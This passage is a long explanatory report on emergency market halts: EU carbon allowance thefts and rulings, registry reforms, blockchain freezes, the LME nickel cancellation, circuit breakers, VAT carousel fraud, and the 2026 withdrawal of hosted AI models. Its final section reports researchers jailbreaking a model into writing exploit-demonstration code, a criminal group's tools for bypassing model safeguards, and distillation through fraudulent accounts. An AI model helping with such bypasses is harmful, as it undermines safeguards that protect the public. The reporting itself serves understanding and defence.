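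The judgment was more favourable to innocent buyers than traders had expected in 2011, because it recognised a defence for them. Winnington had asked the right question but lost because it paid without getting an answer. After this ruling, a spot trader who wanted to be safe had to finish checking the seller before paying, which made quick trades with strangers less attractive.

In its commentary, Clifford Chance argues that the reasoning has serious gaps. Under English law, a person normally can't pass on a better title than they have, and the judge didn't consider whether this rule stopped the thief from acquiring title. He also didn't consider whether German law should decide what happened in a German account, probably because neither side had argued for it. The firm also criticises him for failing to separate what a buyer knows from whether the buyer acts in good faith. These objections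 matter more for later cases than for this one, because on the judge's findings Winnington would have struggled to qualify as a good-faith buyer under almost any test.

### Holcim v Commission

Holcim, the cement company that had lost 1.6 million allowances from its Romanian account in November 2010, pursued the Commission rather than a buyer. It asked the Commission to disclose where the allowances were and to block them, but the Commission refused both requests.

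Holcim first applied to join a case in a Belgian court. Another company had asked a judge in Brussels to make the Commission identify the account holders and block the registries that held stolen allowances. In June 2011 the judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction.

Romanian prosecutors had asked for the transaction data in January. On 7 April the EU's anti-fraud office sent them a CD-ROM and a hard drive with 300 gigabytes of data. According to the CJEU, the Commission again refused to give Holcim the data that same day. Holcim then asked the Commission at least to stop anyone from surrendering the allowances. The Commission replied in July that they were still legally valid for surrender.

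Some companies surrendered stolen allowances, which could then never go back to Holcim. *Holcim mulls next move after EU court rejects carbon theft lawsuit* names the power companies International Power and ScottishPower, which said they had bought in good faith without knowing of the reported theft.

In 2012 Holcim sued the EU for the value of the allowances still missing. It claimed more than €17.6 million, based on a price of €14.60 an allowance on the day of the theft plus 8% interest a year. It argued mainly that the Commission had acted unlawfully and, failing that, that the EU should pay even if the Commission had acted lawfully.

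The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed the case in September 2014. Counsel's *Holcim (Romania) SA v European Commission* reports that the court found that Holcim had not shown the Commission's conduct was unlawful, and that the damage was not unusual enough for the EU to owe compensation for lawful conduct. The Court of Justice rejected all 13 grounds of Holcim's appeal in April 2016, according to Carbon Pulse.

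The Court held that the Commission was not at fault for failing to block the stolen allowances, because it had no power to single them out. It also held that registry data was generally confidential. Police forces, tax authorities and certain other public bodies could obtain the data and pass it on to a victim, who could then sue to recover the allowances even if nobody had blocked them. Holcim complained that this protected thieves at the expense of their victims. The Court replied that the rules did take account of victims, and pointed out that the prosecutors had received the data.

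This was a reasonable reading of the rules, but the route it left open was too slow to be much use. The prosecutors waited almost three months for their data, which arrived about three weeks before the annual surrender deadline. Holcim had the right to sue a holder, but the allowances might be gone by the time it found out who the holder was.

Holcim also argued that the Commission had blocked other companies' allowances in early 2010, so it could have blocked Holcim's too. The Court of Justice refused to consider this because it could not re-examine the facts on appeal, so whether the Commission had blocked those allowances remained undecided. Holcim had also sued Romania's environment agency over the theft, but a Romanian court had suspended that case by 2014.

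Armstrong's case concerned the duties of a buyer who had ignored warning signs, while Holcim's concerned the duties of the Commission, which had no power under the rules to do what Holcim wanted. Neither judgment gave victims a way to recover allowances that an honest power company had already surrendered.

### What the EU changed in its registry

The EU has since rewritten its registry rules more than once, and the current text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/1122* (2019), with later amendments. Each of the main safeguards deals with a weakness that the thieves exploited or that their victims ran into, though some of the ideas are older than the January 2011 thefts. According to Clifford Chance's commentary on *Armstrong*, for example, a regulation of October 2010 already contained a version of the rule on good-faith buyers.

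In 2011, a thief could choose the national registry with the worst security. The Commission's central administrator now operates and secures a single Union Registry. A 2023 amendment made the transaction log, previously a separate system that linked the national registries, part of the Union Registry.

National administrators still manage their countries' accounts and decide whether to open new ones, so a lax administrator could still let a criminal in. The central administrator must report every two years on how each country handles accounts, which should at least show the others where practice differs. Barclays had wanted stricter rules that would admit only polluting companies and regulated financial firms. The regulation still defines an account holder more broadly, as a natural or legal person.

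The staged reopening of 2011 would be harder to repeat with a single registry. The Commission could let Germany trade before Lithuania because the two ran separate registries. A flaw in today's shared registry would affect every country at once, so officials would probably have to reopen by type of account or transaction instead.

The speed of transfers was another weakness. Thieves had sold Blackstone's allowances long before its staff noticed the theft. When the last registry reopened, Connie Hedegaard, the EU's climate commissioner, said that the Commission was working on a delay before allowances are delivered, along with better ways to detect and respond to trouble. A delay gives the owner time to notice an unauthorized transfer and have it stopped. It would have needed to last about a day to help Blackstone.

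Delaying every transfer would inconvenience companies that trade with the same partners each week. The regulation's article on the *Trusted account list* lets an account holder name accounts in advance, so routine transfers to them can go through with fewer checks. A thief's newly opened account won't be on the list unless the thief can use a stolen password to add it.

Second approval guards against the mistake that Armstrong's employee made in answering a phishing email. A second authorised person has to confirm any transfer that the first orders, so a thief has to deceive both people or get into both of their accounts.

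Holcim had found that nobody at the European Commission could freeze particular allowances. The Commission's current rules let a national administrator suspend access to allowances after a suspected fraud, on its own initiative or when the relevant national authorities instruct it to. The administrator can also carry out transactions that law enforcement orders. Each country must give the Commission an emergency telephone number for security incidents.

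With these powers, an administrator could respond more narrowly than was possible in 2011, by freezing the suspect allowances first. A market-wide suspension would be easier to justify if that failed or if nobody could tell which allowances were affected.

The hardest problem was deciding who owned the stolen allowances. Under a regulation of November 2011, quoted by Clifford Chance, a buyer who acts in good faith gets an allowance "free of any defects in the title of the transferor". The European Commission takes the same approach in the preamble to the current regulation, reasoning that because allowances are electronic and interchangeable, their presence in an account should establish title to them. The current regulation also treats an allowance as located in the country whose administrator manages the account, which gives courts a starting point for the question about German law that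 nobody raised in *Armstrong*.

National courts still have to decide what good faith means. A buyer like Winnington would probably fail to show it, but a buyer who missed a less obvious warning might succeed in one country and not in another. Clifford Chance notes that the EU rule doesn't mention notice of a defect in title, which English judges had treated as separate from good faith.

The EU allows completed transfers to be reversed only in limited cases. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1253* gives account holders up to 30 working days to request the reversal of certain transactions made by mistake. It doesn't give theft victims a general right to take allowances back from whoever now holds them.

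Under these rules, a company in Holcim's position would still lose its allowances once an honest buyer had them. Owners bear this loss so that people can buy allowances without tracing every previous sale. The rule is easier to defend than it was in 2011, because owners now have a delay on transfers, a second approver and an administrator who can freeze allowances. An owner who notices a theft before the thief finds an honest buyer now has a much better chance of getting the allowances back.

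## What other emergency halts show about speed, cancelled trades and evasion

The European Commission stopped the carbon market in January 2011, more than a day after thieves had sold some of the stolen allowances. The operators of two blockchains have since responded to thefts faster and kept most of the stolen money where it could still be recovered.

### How much a fast stop saved on two blockchains

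A blockchain is a shared record of who owns which digital tokens. Many separate operators called validators, rather than a central registry, confirm each transaction. If enough of them stop, nobody can transfer anything.

On 6 October 2022 attackers exploited a flaw in the bridge of BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain with close ties to the crypto exchange Binance. A bridge is a service that moves tokens between blockchains. According to Binance's *A Massive Exploit on BNB Chain*, the attackers took 2 million BNB, the chain's own token, in two transactions. Fortune's *Binance Smart Chain halts after exploit* (2022) quotes Binance's chief executive as saying that the exploit had "resulted in extra BNB", and the attackers hadn't emptied anyone's account.

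Nobody could stop the chain alone. BNB Chain (2022) explained that its staff had to contact validators one by one. The chain had 26 active validators out of 44, and their different time zones delayed the halt. CryptoNewz's *BNB Smart Chain Resumes Operations After $100M Exploit* (2022) reports that trading resumed at about 06:40 UTC the next morning, after the validators had installed an update that closed the flaw and froze the hackers' accounts.

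By the time of the halt, the attackers had moved about $127 million to other blockchains, but nearly $429 million was still on BNB Smart Chain, according to figures from a security firm in The Block's *BNB Chain resumes service after hacker siphons at least $100 million*. The halt therefore trapped about 77% of the total. It probably saved less than that, because selling so many tokens at once would have pushed the price down.

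The prospect of a halt may also have made the attackers hurry. Zellic's *Binance Bridge Hack in Layman's Terms* argues that they probably expected one and so moved as much money as they could to other blockchains, whose operators had little incentive to freeze it for BNB.

The BNB halt stopped every user, but in May 2025 the validators of another blockchain, Sui, froze only the attackers' accounts, so other users could keep trading. The attackers had drained about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. According to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*, they moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum, a larger blockchain, before the validators blocked them, and the freeze trapped the other $162 million. That is 73% of the total, nearly the same share as the BNB halt trapped. The freeze worked because most of the money was still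 in two accounts visible on the public record.

The validators could freeze the money but not return it, since only the attackers could sign transfers from their accounts. They therefore voted on a software change that would move the money without the attackers' signatures. The Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) sets out the voting rules. Each validator's vote counted in proportion to its stake, the tokens it and its backers had committed to the network. Validators representing more than half of the total stake had to vote yes or no, and the yes votes had to outweigh the noes. The Foundation left out its own stake to stay neutral.

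Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes. The change applied to only two transactions, one for each of the attackers' accounts. They sent the money to a trust account that needed four of six keys to open. Cetus, the Foundation and the security auditor OtterSec each held two keys. Cetus planned to cover the rest of its customers' losses from its own funds and a loan from the Foundation.

The main objection is that validators who can freeze a thief's funds can freeze anyone's. Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compares the vote with Ethereum's decision to restore the funds stolen in the earlier DAO hack, a decision that split the Ethereum community. BNB Chain said that "Decentralized chains are not designed to be stopped" just after its own validators had stopped it.

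The objection correctly describes what validators can do. Sui's software change covered only two transactions, but the same validators could later vote for another change. The vote also did not constrain the freeze, which the validators had imposed days earlier. A network with more validators, and more independent ones, would be harder to abuse in this way but slower to stop. BNB Chain had found even 26 validators difficult to reach.

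### The cancelled nickel trades of March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) suspended its nickel market on 8 March 2022 because the price was out of control, not because of theft. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), a decision by the British financial regulator, the price of the main nickel contract had more than trebled since the previous Friday.

Some firms had large short positions, which lose money when the price rises. A short seller can close the position by buying nickel contracts, but that pushes the price up further. The LME's clearing house, which stands between every buyer and seller, also demands more collateral, called margin, from members whose positions are losing money. The largest cause of the price swings was the interaction between the exchange and very large positions in private deals, which the LME couldn't see at the time.

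The LME had price bands to keep out extreme orders, but staff could widen them or switch them off. The overnight team in Hong Kong believed its most important job was to let genuine trades through. It kept widening the nickel bands in the early hours of 8 March and switched them off at about 4.49 a.m. London time, when the price was $60,000 a tonne. By 6.08 a.m. the price had risen to $101,365.

Only senior managers could stop the market, and they were off duty in London. The Hong Kong team's routine emails about the price went to mailboxes that nobody monitored at night, and nobody had told the team to phone if nickel kept rising. A board member happened to wake at about 5.30 a.m. and saw the price on his phone. The managers suspended trading at 8.15 a.m., two hours after the peak, without knowing that their staff had switched off the bands.

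The LME then had to decide what to do about the morning's trades. If these had stood, the clearing house would have had to demand about $19.75 billion from members at short notice, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024). The previous morning's demand, for $5.1 billion, had already set a record, and several members had paid it late. Fearing that several members would default, the LME announced at 12.05 p.m. that it was cancelling every nickel trade since midnight. These trades had a face value of $13.373 billion.

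The LME could cancel the trades with relatively few complications because the main contract was for delivery in three months, so the buyers hadn't yet received any metal. In the carbon thefts, by contrast, stolen allowances had already gone to new owners.

The cancellation was still very costly for some traders. The hedge fund Elliott Associates, which had bet on a rise in nickel and sold into the surge, said it had lost about $456 million in profits. Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sued. Elliott complained that the LME hadn't asked for its views, investigated why the price was rising, or worked out when the market had become disorderly. Jane Street said traders should be able to trust "that trades entered in good faith are respected" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*).

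The High Court dismissed both claims in November 2023. Elliott appealed and lost in October 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025, according to the London Metal Exchange. Under British law, an exchange owes no damages for its regulatory decisions unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights. To win damages, Elliott therefore had to show that the LME had violated its right to property. Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains that the Court of Appeal accepted that Elliott's agreements were property, but they had been subject to the LME's power to cancel from the start, so the cancellation took nothing Elliott had a firm right to keep.

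Elliott's complaint about the cut-off is stronger than its defeat suggests. The LME cancelled trades back to midnight, including those made before the steepest part of the rise. A cut-off at 4.49 a.m. would have let those earlier trades stand, but the price had already risen 20% that morning, so margin calls would probably still have broken the previous day's record.

The London Metal Exchange (LME) set two conditions for reopening in its *Nickel Suspension Update* (2022), published on the day of the suspension. It had to prepare procedures for a safe restart, and to analyse whether holders of large opposing positions might agree to cancel them out. Few holders were interested, and the LME dropped the idea. It still counted the second condition as met, because it had only promised an analysis. The LME could satisfy both conditions without showing that the danger had passed. The best evidence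 that it had passed was a large client's announcement that a group of banks was supporting it. The LME mentions this announcement in its *Nickel Market Update* (2022), which set the restart for 8 a.m. on 16 March.

To prepare for the restart, the LME also postponed deliveries for a week, required members to report large private nickel positions every day, and limited how far the price could move in a day, at first to 5% in either direction. When trading restarted, the price fell straight to the lower limit, $45,590. A software fault then let a few trades through below that limit, so the LME stopped electronic nickel trading again and cancelled those trades too, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Nickel Trading Update* (2022). Electronic trading resumed at 2 p.m.

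According to S&P Global (2022), the LME widened the limit to 8% the next day, and the price fell by the full 8% within about a minute of the electronic market's opening. On 18 March the LME raised the limit to 12%. Daily limits can mean that a market takes several days to reach the price at which people want to trade, but they give members time to find the money for each day's margin. The LME did not resume overnight trading in nickel until March 2023.

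In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9,245,900, after a 30% discount for settling. The fine was for weak controls before the suspension, not for suspending the market or cancelling trades. The FCA also criticised the LME for not keeping a reliable log of its changes to the price bands. The LME took more than two months to tell the regulator that the bands had been off.

In reply, the LME pointed out that the FCA had not found that price bands could have prevented the disorder, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025). But the FCA did find that the price rose much faster with the bands off. A slower rise would have given the managers more time to act before the price reached $100,000.

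### Automatic pauses and the rush to sell

An automatic pause takes effect without anyone having to order it. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Exchanges measure each fall from the previous day's close, and after 3.25 p.m. only the 20% threshold applies. On four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the index fell far enough to trigger the first pause but not the second.

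China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 with much tighter thresholds. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day (BOFIT, a review by the Bank of Finland, 2016). On 4 January, the rule's first day, the 5% pause came at about 1.13 p.m. (CFA Institute, *China's Circuit Breaker*, 2016). Prices fell again after the pause, and the market closed early.

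On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening. That time included the 15-minute pause, so investors had only about 13 minutes to trade, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). The Chinese regulator withdrew the rule that night. Its spokesman denied that the rule was the main cause of the slump but said its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", as reported in *China suspends market circuit breaker mechanism after stock market rout*.

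Analysts quoted in the same report thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. After a 5% fall, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. Anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to do it at once, which brought the closure nearer. The American thresholds leave a gap of six points after the first pause, so investors have less reason to panic. The attackers on BNB Smart Chain had a similar reason to hurry, if Zellic is right that they expected a halt.

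Economists call this rush the magnet effect, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a market-wide threshold makes prices more volatile as they approach it and more likely to hit it. Cho and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits on single shares in Taiwan and found that prices sped up towards the upper limit, but saw only weak signs of this near the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that hits its limit goes into a short auction.

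These findings suggest that traders rush more when they expect to be kept from trading for longer, though differences between the countries might also explain the results. The studies of Taiwan and Spain also provide little evidence about pauses that stop a whole market, which are so rare that researchers have few cases to study.

### Why a tax change ended the BlueNext fraud

A pause can give people time to respond, but it doesn't remove the incentive to commit fraud. In June 2009 the Paris carbon exchange BlueNext closed for two days amid suspicions of value-added tax (VAT) fraud. Sellers collect VAT from buyers and are supposed to pass it on to the government, and businesses can normally claim back the VAT they pay on goods.

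Suppose a fraudster buys 100,000 allowances from another EU country at €10 each. Cross-border purchases were free of VAT, so he pays €1 million. He then sells them in France at the same price plus French VAT of 19.6%, and receives €1,196,000. He owes the government €196,000 but disappears without paying. The French buyer claims the €196,000 back, so the government refunds tax it never received.

The fraudster doesn't need to make a profit on the allowances themselves. He can put the proceeds into another purchase and repeat the fraud quickly, because allowances exist only electronically. Ten rounds would turn his €1 million into almost €6 million. People call this carousel fraud because the same goods can go round and round.

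Estimates of the damage vary widely. Europol's *Carbon Credit fraud causes more than 5 billion euros damage* (2009) put the lost tax at about €5 billion over 18 months, and said fraud made up as much as 90% of trading in some countries. The research firm New Energy Finance thought this was far too high. It estimated that trades covering about 400 million tonnes, or 7% of the market, might have been fraudulent in 2009, according to CEEP's *How Bad is Climate Trading Fraud?* (2010).

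New Energy Finance's estimate implies a loss of about €1.1 billion at the price (€15.80 a tonne) and tax rate (17%) used in that comparison. That is probably too low, because France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, put the French fraud alone at €1.6 billion.

BlueNext noticed signs of trouble well before it stopped spot trading. Financial Afrik's *Comment le grand banditisme a mis à genoux le marché européen* (2016) dates its first discovery of them to autumn 2008, and Revue Banque's *Les escrocs au pays des traders* (2010) reports that BlueNext alerted France's anti-money-laundering unit in April 2009. On 2 June, trading reached a record 20 million allowances in a day. The French registry closed on Thursday 4 and Friday 5 June, and BlueNext stopped spot trading on Monday 8 June, while futures trading continued.

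*Bluenext suspends trading following VAT exemption for carbon* reports that BlueNext said it suspended trading because members needed time to adjust their systems to the French government's exemption of carbon allowances from VAT. *Revue Banque* says the real purpose was to clear out the fraud. The exemption was in force when the exchange reopened on Wednesday 10 June. Traders exchanged 2.5 million allowances that day, compared with a daily average of 9.4 million over the previous four weeks, according to Boselli and Szabo of Reuters.

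The exemption explains the end of the French fraud much better than the pause does. If BlueNext had only closed for two days, the fraudsters could have started again on Wednesday. Once sellers no longer charged VAT, the fraudsters had no tax to steal. One quiet day is weak evidence, since some members may still have been adjusting their systems, but *Statistical evidence of tax fraud on the carbon allowances market* supports the same conclusion. Its model of the market performed badly during the fraud and improved rapidly soon after governments changed the law.

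Some of the fraud probably moved abroad. *Carbon market VAT scrutiny shifts to Climex* reports that trading on the Dutch exchange Climex jumped by 49% in June while volumes across all the European exchanges fell. The Dutch government responded by making the buyer responsible for the tax from 15 July, so that a dishonest seller would never receive the money. Britain and Spain also changed their rules, but the loophole stayed open in other countries. KUNA's *EU Losses 5 Bln Euros Due To VAT-Fraud In Carbon Credits* reports that the Italian power exchange halted all its carbon trading in late 2010, and that the authorities raided about 150 companies weeks later.

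| Halt | Trigger | Who decided | Time to stop | Duration | What it recovered | Where activity moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlueNext, June 2009 | Suspected VAT fraud and a change in tax rules | The exchange | About two months after its alert to the authorities | Two days | Nothing | Probably to Dutch and later Italian exchanges |
| Chinese shares, January 2016 | Moves of 5% and 7% in an index | Nobody; the pause was automatic | Immediate | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | Nothing to recover | Investors probably sold earlier |
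| LME nickel, March 2022 | Disorderly rise in price | The exchange's managers | About two hours after the peak | 15 minutes short of eight days | No theft; the LME cancelled $13.373 billion of trades | Private deals were outside the suspension |
| BNB Smart Chain, October 2022 | Theft through a bridge | Validators, at BNB Chain's request | After about $127 million had left | Overnight | Trapped nearly $429 million | Other blockchains |
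| Sui, May 2025 (account freeze) | Theft from Cetus | Validators | After about $61 million had left | Seven days until the vote to move the money | $162 million | Ethereum |

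## Suspending access to a hosted model

A company that hosts an AI model can stop it more easily than BNB Chain could stop its blockchain, because the company and its cloud partners control all the servers it runs on. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer within five hours of receiving a letter from the US government. It restored them on 1 July.

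A provider can usually deal with trouble by stopping much less than a whole model.

### Controls from narrow to wide

Programs send requests to a hosted model through an API, an interface between pieces of software. Each request includes a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer. A provider's narrowest option is to revoke one key. The customer's other keys still work, and the provider can issue a new one, so this suits an honest customer whose key has leaked. Closing the account cuts the customer off altogether.

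A provider can also block one type of request for everybody. Anthropic does this with classifiers, which are small AI systems that read requests and answers and stop the ones that look harmful. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four groups, ranging from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones. Fable 5 blocks the prohibited uses and high-risk "dual use" work, including penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems and report the weaknesses. A criminal might send an identical request, and Anthropic says a classifier can rarely determine from the text who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Anthropic expects to block such work until it has a better way of limiting access to people it trusts.

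Slowing the service means limiting how many requests a customer may send in a given time. This seriously hinders someone who needs millions of answers but hardly affects a hacker who needs only one good answer.

A provider can pass a request to an older or weaker model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The user may still get an answer, but needs to know which model wrote it. Before the June withdrawal, even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic has since promised to notify users when it blocks a request.

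Finally, the provider can withdraw one model from everyone and leave its others running. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 available in June, so customers who had lost Fable 5 could switch to it.

The narrower controls require the provider to know more. It can revoke a stolen key only if it knows the key was stolen, and it can block a type of request only if it can recognise such requests. It can withdraw a model while knowing almost nothing about the problem, which makes withdrawal tempting in the first hours of an emergency. The case for withdrawal weakens as the provider learns who or what is causing the problem.

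### Customers the developer can't see

Many people use a hosted model without dealing with its developer. Some buy access through a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, and others use another company's software with the model built in. The developer may then know only the platform or the software company. If one of that company's customers misbehaves, the developer has to either ask the company to find and close the account or cut off all of the company's customers.

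Resale also complicates a full withdrawal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, lists places where a withdrawn model might still be in use. A company's internal tools might call it, or a vendor might still send requests to it through a secondary platform. Some programs adopt the latest model automatically, so a business could have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. The firm advised businesses to trace these connections and record when access stopped and which model replaced it.

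Reopening also takes longer through resellers. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, and customers of the three cloud platforms regained access soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

### Stolen keys and fraudulent accounts

The best-documented theft of model access involved Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten foreign defendants, accusing them of stealing customers' keys and using the keys to run a hacking service. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft noticed the abuse in late July and found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Customers had presumably published them by mistake.

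In 2025 Microsoft named four members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139. They lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025). Information Security Buzz describes a three-tier business in which creators wrote tools to bypass the models' safeguards, providers distributed the tools, and users made the forbidden material, including sexual images of people who had not consented. Customers whose keys the group misused could face large bills, because the company hosting a model charges them for every request made with their keys.

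Revoking a stolen API key works better than freezing a stolen carbon allowance. Once revoked, the key is worthless to whoever holds it, whereas a stolen allowance keeps its value as it moves from account to account. Microsoft therefore had no reason to suspend Azure OpenAI for everybody.

Revoking a stolen key doesn't stop the thieves from finding another that was carelessly published, which is probably why Microsoft took legal action against the people who ran the scheme. The action seems to have unsettled them. CISO2CISO reports that some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another after a related seizure and the unsealing of court filings.

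Fraudulent accounts can also be used to copy a model. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek in China, of extracting its models' abilities this way. Someone copying a model can spread the questions over many accounts opened under false names, so that no single account looks unusual. Closing the accounts stops further copying but can't retrieve the answers already collected, so the provider has to spot the pattern early and verify customers' identities before restoring their access.

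Closing accounts also fails when the weakness is in the model's safeguards, because any customer could exploit it. In June 2026, the people known to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards were researchers at Amazon. They reported their findings, so closing their account would not have made anyone safer.

### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in software.

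Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's researchers got round the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

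Accounts of Friday's events differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier sign that the government considered Fable 5 a national security threat. According to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, attributes the 90-minute deadline to the formal order, but both news accounts place it before the order.

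The order arrived by letter at 5.21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. The Commerce Department uses this kind of letter, called an "is informed" letter, to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

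Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An expert quoted in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, believed the department had never used the first power before.

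Lawyers disagree about whether either power covers a hosted model, because a user abroad receives the model's answers but not the model. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which officials concluded that using cloud software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless called the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

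An "is informed" letter suits an emergency because it takes effect quickly and needs little agreement within government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that no other department had to approve it, according to S&P Global (2026). Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Skipping that review saved time, but it also meant no other department had to examine whether a worldwide restriction was necessary.

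### Why Americans lost access too

The letter didn't order a shutdown. In principle, Anthropic could have gone on serving American customers without a licence.

The difficulty was a rule about "deemed exports". Steptoe, another law firm, explains that when a company gives a foreign national inside the United States access to controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The rule covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so a German engineer visiting an office in Chicago would have needed a licence to use Fable 5, as would Anthropic's own foreign employees.

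Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card or IP address may show roughly where a customer is, but not their citizenship, and employees from several countries may share an American company's account. Mistakes carried criminal penalties and there was no time to build a checking system, so the only safe way to comply that evening was to switch the models off for everyone.

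Commerce could have limited the licence requirement to China, Russia and similar countries, which would have fitted the regulation it relied on. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for extending those grounds to every foreign person worldwide. But Anthropic already blocked its products inside China, so a narrower letter might have changed very little. Officials who thought the existing blocks were easy to evade had some reason to want a broader requirement, though that doesn't explain why they needed to cut off Britain and Canada.

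Two weeks later, the government approved a list of organisations and let all their employees, including foreigners, regain access. This was more workable than sorting individual users by nationality. But Anthropic couldn't have compiled such a list in 90 minutes, and it wouldn't have helped the general public.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in countries of concern might use the models. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get around Fable 5's safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

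David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller account on X the next day, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was plainly serious. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

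Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. In tests reported only by Anthropic, many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic says every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

More than 80 security executives and researchers signed an open letter against the restrictions. The letter named several other models that could do the same work, including Kimi, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said Fable 5 could demonstrate a flaw but only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

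Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report on the bypass and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, but she said it wasn't paying her, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) reproduces. She is the best independent witness in the case, but her opinion rests on reading a report that Anthropic chose to show her rather than on repeating the tests.

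Steptoe reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration and found the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning." Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, but didn't give them an assessment that outsiders could check.

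Anthropic focused on what this bypass had unlocked, which on the available evidence was very little, while officials were at least as worried about what the next one might unlock. One official told Axios that they didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos, so a more complete failure of its safeguards could give the public abilities that weaker models don't have.

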